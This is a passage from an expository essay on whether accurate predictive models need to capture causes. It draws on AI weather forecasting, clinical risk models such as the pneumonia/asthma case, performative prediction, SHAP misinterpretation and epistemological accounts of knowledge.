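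Suppose two such networks did predict equally well. On the predictive view, they would be equally correct about undisturbed planets. On the causal view, the Newtonian network would be better, because it should still work after an intervention. If a spacecraft hit an asteroid and changed its course, the Newtonian network would need only two positions from after the collision, while the other would at first fit an ellipse mostly to positions from the old orbit. On the decision-relative view, either network would do for an almanac, but someone planning the collision should use the Newtonian one.

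The Newtonian network is less causal than its name suggests, though. Liu and colleagues gave every sun in the training data the same mass, so the network learned how the force depends on distance but not how it depends on mass. If the sun's mass doubled, the network would still compute the old force, because the two positions it takes as input contain no information about the change. Reading a quantity from a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues argue that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a real model of the world, and they speculate that a network with the right mechanism would cope with situations unlike any in its training.

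### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather is a harder test, since the data come from the real atmosphere and people depend on the forecasts. Physics-based weather models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Most AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving such equations. They now beat the physics-based models on many measures of average accuracy.

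In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether an AI model can learn about strong storms from weak ones. They used weather data from 1979 to 2015 and FourCastNet, a model that took relatively little compute to retrain. From one copy of the data, they removed every moment when sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones.

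Removing the strong storms also removed a quarter of the data. To check whether having less data affected the results, the researchers made a control copy that kept all the strong storms but dropped the same amount of data at random. They made two more copies, one without the strong storms in the western Pacific and one without those in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of the four copies and five on the full data, then tested all 25 on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

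The networks trained on the full data or the control copy forecast these storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong storms failed. Pressure in the real storms fell below 970 hectopascals, but in these networks' forecasts it barely went below 980. When a forecast began with an already strong storm, they predicted that it would weaken. Yet they matched the other networks on ordinary weather, weaker storms and even the paths of the strongest storms, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

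The networks could apply what they had learned about strong storms to others that work in the same way, but not to others that merely share a low pressure. The training data still contained pressures below 988 hectopascals, in storms outside the tropics. Those storms get their energy mainly from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Training on storms outside the tropics did not help with tropical cyclones. Networks that lacked strong tropical cyclones from only one ocean did much better on that ocean's Category 5 storms, because they had trained on strong tropical cyclones elsewhere.

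Sun and colleagues partly tested whether the successful networks had learned how cyclones work, by checking the forecasts against one of the main physical relations in a real cyclone. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of the pressure nearly balances the outward effects of the circling wind and the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the networks' forecasts did not keep this balance, and networks trained on the full data came no closer to it than those that failed. So a network could forecast the strongest storms reasonably well without reproducing this balance.

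AI models have since become the best single source of forecasts for real hurricanes. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which Google DeepMind developed with help from forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center. Its average error in predicting a storm's position five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 kilometres for the leading physics-based global model. WeatherNext Cyclones also predicted wind strength better than a specialised physics-based hurricane model. Alet and colleagues argue that these results challenge the view that machine learning does poorly on extreme events.

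The WeatherNext Cyclones results are compatible with the FourCastNet experiment. The model's training data included records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones, many of them very strong, so the tests did not involve storms of a strength missing from that data. Physics-based models still help. Averaging the model's wind forecasts with the hurricane center's usual blend of forecasts reduced the blend's errors by 5% to 14%, and at longer range the blend alone was more accurate than the AI model alone.

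*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed results for FGN, another DeepMind model. FGN forecast a storm's position better than the European physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored, but its peak winds were still too weak. After Chalumeau and colleagues corrected for this, FGN's winds and pressures varied together much as they do in the reference data, although its training had scored each variable separately. The model had apparently learned a physical relation that it wasn't trained to reproduce. Chalumeau and colleagues point out that its accuracy does not show which mechanisms it learned.

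AI weather models also have difficulty with unfamiliar extremes other than cyclones. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines about 249,000 cases from 2020 in which the temperature or wind at some location broke its record for that month. Three leading AI models were mostly more accurate than the European physics-based model across all weather, but less accurate on these records. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken.

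Testing only on record-breaking days would favour a model that predicts records too often, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the models on days when a model had forecast a record. The physics-based model still did better. Zhang and colleagues tested older AI models that give a single forecast, and they only suspect that newer models that give a range of possible outcomes have the same fault. A local record may also be easier to forecast if the training data include similar weather elsewhere. They suggest this may be why GraphCast, one of the models they tested, predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well.

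### Less like physics, more accurate

In a physics-based weather model, a tiny disturbance grows very quickly at small scales and then spreads to larger ones. This *butterfly effect* limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. AI weather models don't have it. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) also trained AI models to work backwards, from later weather to earlier weather. One of them had useful skill up to 6.5 days into the past, while its forward version had useful skill up to 9.1 days into the future. Solving the physical equations backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing smooth out small differences, and reversing these processes makes every small error grow rapidly.

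Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both oddities to training data that omit small, fast motions of the air. A model can therefore learn the typical effect of these motions on large weather systems without their rapidly growing errors. Pangu-Weather, one of the AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested, comes in versions that advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version, whose training data include faster changes, behaves much more like a physics-based model, but its forecasts are useful for only 2 days.

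Shorter steps also give errors more chances to build up, which may account for part of that loss. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a small artificial system where they could control what the data contained. Training on every variable at the shortest time step produced the most physically realistic behaviour, but the forecasts were about seven times worse than those from training on the large-scale variables at longer steps.

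As with the orbits, the more accurate model was less like the known equations. It may still be causal, because causes can be described at several levels, as Haavelmo's car was. A rule for how large weather systems develop may be causal at its own level even if it omits every gust. Work by Hakim and Masanam, cited by Sun and colleagues, provides some evidence for this. Hakim and Masanam added local disturbances unlike anything in the training data and found that AI weather models could predict the atmosphere's response. That is much closer to a test of intervention than a forecast score is.

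### Whether scale will solve the problem

Developers of language models have relied heavily on scale, meaning larger networks, more data and more computation. Researchers who doubt that scale will lead models to causal rules call the problem *causal confusion*, and argue that more data may not help if an important variable is missing.

Suppose a model predicts whether a man will buy ice cream from whether he is wearing shorts, without data on the weather. When he wears shorts on a sunny day, he buys ice cream 90% of the time. When he wears them on a dull day, he buys it 25% of the time. If 60% of the shorts-wearing days in the training data are sunny, the best prediction is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 25% = 64%. In a place where only 20% of shorts-wearing days are sunny, the right figure is 38%. More records from the original mix of places would only make the 64% estimate more precise. Adding records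 from the new place would lower the prediction, but the model would not predict 38% there unless it could tell the places apart.

The doubters' second point is that people use these models to act. A shop assistant who handed out shorts to sell more ice cream would be intervening, and the training data contain no such cases. Something similar can happen when a language model writes. In its training data, people wrote the earlier part of each text, so a strange statement there was evidence about what the writer knew or intended. When the model continues its own text, a strange statement may be a mistake, but the model may still treat it as evidence and build on it.

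People who expect more from scale reply that a large model can often infer the missing variable. If the records also mention sunscreen and sunglasses, for example, it may infer that the day was sunny. This weakens the ice cream example considerably, but Bareinboim and colleagues proved that observations alone almost never determine the effects of interventions.

Another reply is that causal rules are compact. A single account of how sunshine affects people could cover shorts, ice cream, sunburn and crowded beaches, so a model that has to summarise more and more data should eventually learn it instead of a long list of separate patterns. The orbit experiments count somewhat against this, because one short law generated all 20 billion tokens and training did not lead to it. But ellipses summarised those data just as well, and there may be fewer such alternatives in everyday life.

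The most persuasive reply, which also counts against Fokoué, is that language models train on text that includes causal explanations and reports of experiments. Most people also learned that smoking causes cancer by reading or hearing about it, not by running a trial. The doubters answer that a model may learn to write correctly about causes without using that knowledge in its other predictions.

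Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the missing values. They repeated this for five solar systems. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models had surely seen Newton's law in training. Multiplying each known value by the squared distance from the sun would have given nearly the same number every time. The test shows that a model can fail to apply a law it could easily state, but the test was small, and much stronger models now exist.

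Developers can also train a model further on the results of its own actions, which gives it data about interventions. The doubters worry that the model may just replace its old correlations with others that hold in the new setting. Whether it does probably depends on how varied the new data are. In the cyclone experiment, removing a random quarter of the data made no noticeable difference, but removing the quarter that contained the strong storms ruined the forecasts of such storms. A few strong cyclones from another ocean would probably have helped those networks more than many more years of mild weather.

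## When people act on an accurate prediction

A hurricane takes the same path whether or not anyone forecasts it, so a coastal town can act on an accurate forecast without knowing what steers the storm. A hospital that chooses treatments by each patient's predicted risk of death does need to consider what causes that risk, because the treatments change it. People who disagree over whether a non-causal rule is good enough often have different kinds of decisions in mind.

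### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, separate the two kinds with a formula. An official chooses an action X₀, and her payoff π depends on the action and on an outcome Y, such as rain. If she changes the action slightly, her payoff changes by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is what the action is worth if the outcome stays fixed. That usually depends on what the outcome will be, so she has to predict Y. The second term is how much the outcome matters to her, multiplied by how much her action changes it. To calculate this term, she has to know the causal effect of her action on Y.

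Taking an umbrella involves only the first term, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. Suppose staying dry in the rain has a value of 5 and the nuisance of carrying an umbrella has a value of −1. If the chance of rain is p, taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5p − 1, so she should take it whenever the chance is above 20%. She needs an accurate forecast, and it doesn't matter how the forecaster made it.

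Dancing for rain in a drought is worthwhile only if it brings rain, so the decision turns on the second term. If the dance costs 1, the first term is −1 whether or not it rains, and only the second is unknown. If rain is worth 100, the dance is worth

100 × (increase in the chance of rain) − 1.

Trying to make it rain is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of rain by more than one percentage point. A forecast of 10% or 90%, however accurate, doesn't help someone decide whether to try.

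Kleinberg and colleagues' real example of an umbrella problem is hip and knee replacement. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year gets little from it. They used records of 98,090 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, who had such an operation in 2010. About 4% died between one and twelve months afterwards. They trained a model on two thirds of the patients, using 3,305 variables from their insurance claims, and ranked the rest by predicted risk. Of the riskiest tenth, 24% died in that period. They estimate that giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients of ordinary risk would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year across Medicare, but would also postpone surgery for about 38,500 high-risk patients who would have lived.

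This decision requires some causal knowledge, though not of what causes the deaths. The second term is zero only if the operation has no effect on whether the patient survives the year. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month partly because surgery can cause them. They also took for granted that a new joint relieves pain, just as the official knows that an umbrella keeps off the rain. And they checked whether the riskiest patients might have the most to gain. Those patients had about as many doctor's visits for joint pain, physical therapy sessions and injections as the others, which suggests that they did not.

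Some of the same economists later estimated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) call each algorithm a "free lunch", though they recommend more development and careful evaluation rather than immediate expansion.

### Low risk because of the treatment

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The researchers hoped that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Gregory Cooper and colleagues published one of the comparisons in 1997. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression,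 a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. But another method, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than the others, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked well. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

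Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 15% die without it, while 10% of other patients die under their usual care. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a death rate of 5% for asthmatics and 10% for everyone else. If the hospital treats 100 asthmatics and 900 others next year as it did before, the model correctly forecasts 5 + 90 = 95 deaths. A manager who only has to plan for that number can rely on it. But a doctor who used the same rule to decide whom to send home would start with the asthmatics, and deaths among those 100 patients would rise from 5 to 15.

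Held-out testing would not reveal the danger, because the asthmatics in the test records also had intensive care. More records of the same kind would not reveal it either. The doctor needs the 15% figure, but the hospital has no data on asthmatics without intensive care, just as Marschak's tax office had no data on taxes other than 4.

The researchers decided not to use the neural networks, so the networks harmed no patients. They could have corrected what the networks had learned about asthma, but they worried that they could not read the networks to find similar problems. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get especially aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but let them change the weight.

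Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate but still readable model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients in the original project. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, and the researchers suspect that prompt or aggressive treatment also explains these patterns. They propose letting experts delete or redraw the part of the model for such a condition.

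Deleting the asthma input may not be enough. In the invented example, a model without it would predict 9.5% for everyone, which is still far below the 15% risk of an asthmatic whom the hospital sends home. An expert would have to supply the higher figure from other knowledge. The corrected model would be better for deciding whom to send home but worse at forecasting deaths under current care, because it would predict 15 deaths among the 100 asthmatics when 5 will occur.

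In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found similar patterns in more recent records, which came from one hospital system's intensive care units and formed three data sets collected over three decades. In all three, the risk of death was low for patients whose blood sodium was in the healthy range of 135 to 145 units. The risk rose above that range but fell again beyond about 150. Patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145, apparently because doctors treated the severe cases aggressively. Lengerich and colleagues warn that a hospital relying on an accurate model of these data could divert treatment from the patients who benefit most.

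### Predictions that change what they predict

If a hospital had sent asthmatics home, it would soon have found out that the 5% prediction was wrong for them. Some wrong predictions are harder to detect because acting on them makes them come true.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general account of this in "Performative Prediction" (2020). They call a prediction *performative* if using it changes the outcomes it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The distribution of cases then depends on the model. A model is *performatively stable* if, on the distribution that arises when people use it, no other setting of the parameters has a lower average error. A developer who retrained a stable model on the data it had helped to produce would get the same model back.

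Suppose a bank gives every borrower the same predicted chance of default, q, and sets its interest rate accordingly. The actual default rate is then

0.2 + 0.5q.

Before the bank has a model, 20% of borrowers default. A model trained on those records predicts 20%, so the bank raises its interest rate and 30% default. Retraining raises the prediction to 30%, and then 35% default. With continued retraining, the predicted and actual default rates both approach 40%, which is the stable prediction because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

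Each retraining halves the distance to 40%, because raising the prediction by one point raises defaults by half a point. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the measure of error meets certain conditions and people's behaviour responds weakly enough to the model. If the response is too strong, retraining may never converge.

A stable model is not always the most accurate one available. When the bank predicts 40%, the average squared error is 0.24 (counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0). If it had predicted 0% for everyone, 20% would have defaulted and the error would have been 0.20. The bank can't learn this from its latest records, because 40% is the best prediction for the borrowers it charged the high rate. Anyone who holds the predictive view already has to say which population a model should be accurate on, and here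 that population depends on which model the bank uses.

### Harm that leaves accuracy intact

Doctors sometimes reserve a treatment for patients with a good outlook, because it is scarce or has serious side effects. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer of them. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

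Suppose half the patients have slow tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. With ties counting as half in the AUC, the figures are

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
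| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

A tenth of all the patients die earlier because of the model, and its measured accuracy improves. The centre stopped treating the patients the model already ranked lower, so their deaths make the ranking look better.

A model can also become less accurate because doctors used its predictions to help patients. Suppose a model sorts patients into two equally large groups. Without a preventive drug, 30% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group would have a heart attack. Doctors start giving the drug to the high-risk group, which halves its rate to 15%. The overall rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it even though using it had prevented heart attacks.

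Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their main results for a simple setting in which the model uses one new yes-or-no fact about each patient, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes in this setting, so a hospital can tell whether the model did harm if it knows whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, whether doctors previously treated everyone, and whether the AUC rose or fell. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions. Simulations in the 2023 preprint by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues suggest that the problem can arise without extreme conditions, and that the AUC can rise by more than 0.1 while patients do worse.

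AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A model is *calibrated* if its percentages are right. For example, 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival should survive. The cancer centre could have discovered the harm by checking calibration, because the model predicted that 40% of the patients with fast tumours would survive and only 20% did. But van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers check calibration much less often than ranking.

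They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, then it changed treatment only for patients whose outcome the treatment doesn't affect. Such a model can't improve the outcome it predicts. Their conclusion that it is useless for decision-making goes too far, because a prediction can help someone make a decision without changing the outcome, as a rain forecast helps an official decide whether to take an umbrella. If joint replacement doesn't affect survival, Kleinberg and colleagues' model should stay calibrated when surgeons act on it, and it would still spare some dying patients a painful operation.

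Self-fulfilling predictions can also prevent doctors from learning that a treatment has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital might refuse ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including patients who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital would have no way to notice, because none of them would be getting it.

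A prediction can be self-fulfilling even if it would have come true anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors stop treating a patient because they expect him to die, his death looks the same in the records whether or not treatment would have saved him.

### The right action from a wrong estimate

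When an action changes the outcome, choosing well depends on the action's causal effect, but people can often choose well with a poor estimate of that effect. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue this in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*. In one of their examples, a firm sends a customer an offer if it expects the offer to raise her chance of buying by at least one percentage point. Suppose the true effect is 3 points, and one model estimates 10 points while another estimates 0.5. Only the first model leads the firm to make the right choice and send the offer, even though its estimate is much further from the truth.

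Biased data can be more useful than an experiment when a decision depends only on whether an effect exceeds a threshold. Suppose a firm makes an offer only if it estimates the effect to be at least 1 point, and the true effect is 3. A small randomized experiment might give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 4 points. That estimate will fall below 1 about 31% of the time, and the firm will wrongly withhold the offer. The firm's ordinary sales records might give an estimate centred on 10, because its staff usually send offers to people who were going to buy anyway. But with enough records, the standard error might be only 1 point, so the estimate would almost never fall below the threshold.

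The bias is harmless only because it pushes the estimate in the right direction. If the offer had no effect on a customer, the same 7-point bias would make the firm waste an offer. But if the firm can make only a fixed number of offers, it only has to rank its customers, and a bias that is the same for everyone doesn't change the ranking.

Fernández-Loría and Provost also show that a model can be used to choose whom to target with an ad without estimating the ad's effect. They used data on almost 14 million people from Criteo, an advertising company, which had shown an ad to a random 85% of them. One model estimated how much the ad raised each person's chance of a conversion, such as a purchase. The other was trained only on people who had not seen the ad, and predicted who would convert without it. They tested both models on people left out of training. For any number of people the company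 might target, choosing them with the second model led to at least as many conversions as choosing them with the first, though the second had less than a sixth as much training data.

The non-causal model worked because the facts that predicted conversion also predicted a large effect of the ad, and conversions are much easier to predict than effects. Fernández-Loría and Provost expect this approach to work when outcomes and effects are correlated, when outcomes are easier to estimate, and when the user only has to rank people. It has done badly at choosing which customers to offer an incentive to stay, where the offer can have a negative effect on some. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (2024) warns that a score which doesn't estimate effects may be a poor guide when it matters whether those effects are positive or negative.

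In the invented numbers for the pneumonia case, the patients with the lowest recorded risk gain the most from intensive care, so ranking patients by that risk puts them in the wrong order for treatment. The Criteo model's training data also included what people did without the ad, but the hospital had no equivalent records of asthmatics who went without intensive care.

No one could have known from the non-causal model's predictive accuracy that it was the better guide. Fernández-Loría and Provost could compare the two models only because Criteo had randomly chosen who saw the ad. They write that estimating causal effects remains important for evaluating decisions, even when it isn't necessary for making them.

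### Reading advice off a model's inputs

It is riskier to look inside an accurate model to decide what to change in the world. Many developers use SHAP, a tool that shows how much each input raised or lowered a given prediction. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP's creator Scott Lundberg, warn against treating these contributions as causal effects.

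"Be Careful When Interpreting Predictive Models in Search of Causal Insights" simulates a company that wants to know which subscribers will renew. The researchers wrote the simulation, so they knew the true effect of every input and could compare it with what SHAP showed for a model trained on the data.

| Input | Pattern in the model | True effect on renewal | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | more renewals | none | people who need the product report more bugs and also renew more |
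| Discount | fewer renewals | slightly more renewals | sales staff give bigger discounts to less interested customers |
| Advertising | more renewals | none | the company advertises more to heavy users and after upgrades |
| Sales calls | too small an increase | more renewals | the model attributes part of the effect to other contact with the customer |
| Economy | more renewals | more renewals | the economy varies independently of the other inputs |

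The finance department could still use this model to forecast revenue, since customers who report bugs do renew more often. A team trying to keep customers could not use it to decide what to do, for the same reason that Cartwright couldn't lengthen her life by buying insurance. Nobody would add bugs to a product to please its users, so that error is easy to spot, but the advertising error is more dangerous because it seems like common sense.

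Dillon and colleagues corrected the advertising error with a method called *double machine learning*. It predicts both advertising and renewal from the other inputs, then checks whether the parts it could not predict are correlated. They were not, so the method correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewal. But the same method estimated that discounts had a large negative effect. The simulated company had no record of how much each customer needed the product, so the method could not adjust for it. In such a case, the company would usually have to run an experiment or find something close to one in its records.

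A related mistake is to change one input in a fitted formula and treat the new prediction as what would happen if someone changed that input in reality. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, explains that this fails when the changed input affects other inputs. In the earlier germ example, raising the dose C by 1 raises the severity Y by 1. Someone who puts the higher dose into 0.2C + 0.8S but leaves the fever reading S unchanged would expect a rise of only 0.2.

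Good calibration doesn't prevent these errors. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated hospital patients and trained a well-calibrated model to diagnose kidney disease. Its most important input was whether a patient took insulin, which in the simulation had no effect on the disease. Diabetes caused both the insulin use and the kidney disease, but diabetes was not one of the model's inputs. A doctor who took patients off insulin to protect their kidneys would probably make them sicker.

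Choosing the model that fits best can lead to a worse decision. Vincent (2026), in *Goodness of fit is not the objective in causal-first projects*, simulated a shop that shows ads to people who have already visited its website. The ads raise average spending by 1.79 units per person, 0.99 of which comes from people using the site more. One of his models controlled for use of the site after the ads and for another measure of activity, taken after the purchases. It fitted spending much better than a model without these two variables, but implied that the ads had little or no effect. Holding site use fixed removed more than half of the effect from the estimate, and the later measure distorted the rest. A manager who relied on the better-fitting model might cancel ads that were raising spending.

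### Testing the use of a model

People can also test the use of a model directly, as an intervention. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to a random selection of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. In the cancer example, such a trial would show that 40% of patients survived when doctors used the model and 50% when they did not, regardless of how the AUC changed.

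The trial can measure what happens when doctors act on the model's rule even if that rule rests entirely on symptoms or correlates rather than causes. This gives some support to Broadbent and Grote's argument that researchers need not restrict themselves to causal models. But the evidence applies only to how doctors used the model in the trial. If they change the risk at which they start treatment, or a better drug arrives, the same predictions may lead to different results.

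## Whether an accurate rule can be knowledge

A randomized trial can show that patients do better when their doctors use a model, but it can't settle whether a doctor who believes one of the model's correct predictions knows that it is true. Many philosophers think that knowledge requires being right for the right reasons, and that even a very good record is not enough. If they are correct, an accurate rule that relies on the wrong features might give people true beliefs but not knowledge.

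### True and reliable, but not knowledge

*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman set it out in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979). David Armstrong had already proposed a similar account of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared a belief to a thermometer, and thought that a belief can be knowledge if laws of nature guarantee its truth, as they guarantee that a good thermometer's reading is correct. The reading is an effect of the temperature, so someone who holds this view has no general objection to predicting a thing from its effects.

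In 1963 Edmund Gettier persuaded most philosophers that a justified true belief can still not be knowledge. A standard example, from Russell, is a clock that has stopped at 8:14. Someone who looks at it at 8:14 forms a true belief about the time, and she is justified because clocks are usually right. But she doesn't know the time, because she would have believed it was 8:14 whenever she looked.

*Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976) describes a driver, Henry, who sees a barn from the road and believes it is a barn. Ordinarily we would say he knows it is. But suppose Henry is unaware that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road, and he happens to be looking at a real barn. His belief is true and his eyesight is fine, but most philosophers think he doesn't know it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a façade.

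Goldman had previously held that a person knows a fact only if the fact is causally connected to her belief in the right way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view explains why Smith lacks knowledge in one of Gettier's cases. Smith has misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and so believes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. The belief is true because Brown happens to be in Barcelona, but his being there did not cause Smith to believe it. In Henry's case, the barn does cause his belief, but things that are not barns would produce the same belief, so a causal link between a fact and a belief is not enough for knowledge.

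A model is in Henry's position when it is accurate on its training distribution but someone uses it elsewhere. Suppose 99% of the things that look like barns across the country are barns, but this district has 20 façades for each real barn. Henry's rule is right 99% of the time in the country and about 5% of the time in the district. The rule would get an excellent score on held-out buildings from across the country. When it gives a correct answer in the district, that answer is still partly luck.

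The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes *global* reliability, which is how often a method succeeds across many or all of its uses, from *local* reliability, which is whether it succeeds in situations closely linked to the present one. A test score measures success across one population. Henry lacks local reliability. A reliabilist also has to say which method Henry is using, because he is both "looking at buildings", which is very reliable, and "looking at buildings in this district", which is not. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*, and the predictive view has the same problem in choosing a population.

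### Errors that could easily have happened

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) argues that people should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its answers are right. His main example is the COVID-19 detector that relied partly on the position of patients' shoulders. He thinks that even if such a model were usually right, its users might have only justified true beliefs rather than knowledge.

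He points out that the X-ray model differs from the stopped clock because its method relies on luck, whereas reading clocks is a good method that meets with bad luck. He therefore compares the model to a well-known legal puzzle in which a bus has caused a crash and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. Blaming the company would be right four times out of five, but a court shouldn't punish it on that evidence or stop looking for witnesses, because the figure doesn't bear on who caused this particular crash. Similarly, if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that tells everyone they are healthy will be right 98% of the time without using any information about the patient.

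Vandenburgh explains what is missing with the *safety condition*, which several philosophers have proposed as a requirement for knowledge. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it is true in every situation similar to the actual one in which the person would still believe it. The belief about the time is unsafe because the stopped clock would also have shown 8:14 at 8:15.

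Researchers can partly test a model for safety by constructing such situations. DeGrave and colleagues produced images that combined healthy lungs with the background features of COVID-19 patients' X-rays, and their models did worse on these images. So the models could give the same answer when the disease was absent. A model that tells gulls from warblers by whether the picture contains water would fail a similar test that replaces the gull with a warbler and keeps the water.

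Safety can also depend on where people use a model. Vandenburgh imagines a detector that mistakes SARS for COVID-19. Suppose it flags every patient with either disease. In a hospital with 100 COVID-19 patients and one SARS patient, about 1% of the patients it flags have SARS. In a hospital with 100 of each, half do. He suggests that an error is a nearby possibility if its probability, given the model's answer, exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the correct diagnoses could be knowledge at the first hospital but not at the second, even if the model and the COVID-19 patients' lungs are the same.

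This proposal depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If ten other diseases each made up 4% of the patients the detector flagged as having COVID-19, no single disease would pass the threshold, yet 40% of the diagnoses would be wrong. Adding the errors together would be better, but it would make safety very similar to local reliability.

Knowledge doesn't require a model to resist every possible trick. A zoo could paint mules to look like zebras, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know they are looking at zebras. Vandenburgh similarly argues that adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a model, prevent knowledge only where someone is likely enough to use them. A hospital could therefore protect its doctors' knowledge by keeping attackers out of its computers.

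### Non-causal rules that stay reliable

A model can use an irrelevant feature and still be safe. In Vandenburgh's example, x and y are each 0 or 1, and a model has to report x. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. When x is 0, z is 0. The model is always right, although a tool that shows which inputs affected z would correctly show that y did. An irrelevant feature in the calculation is therefore a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

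This is an easy case, because y never changes the answer. The gull detector's answer does depend on the water, and the two tests of safety conflict. If only 1% of the birds it calls gulls are warblers, the probability test would treat that error as remote, as it treats SARS in the first hospital. The other test, which replaces the bird but keeps the water, treats the error as close, however rare it is. Vandenburgh calls the gull detector unsafe even if it is very reliable in the real world. He acknowledges that birds and backgrounds are not independent, but suggests that we could treat them as if they were, because each can be changed separately. That brings in the causal view's concern with interventions. Someone who accepts only the probability test could say that a birdwatcher knows a bird far out at sea is not a warbler, even if she can't see its shape.

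Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, avoid the question of which situations are close. They instead require people to name the changes they care about. On their account, robustness always involves a *target* that should stay stable, a *modifier* that might change, a *domain* of changes to the modifier, and a *tolerance* for how much the target may change. The target is robust if no change in the domain moves it by more than the tolerance.

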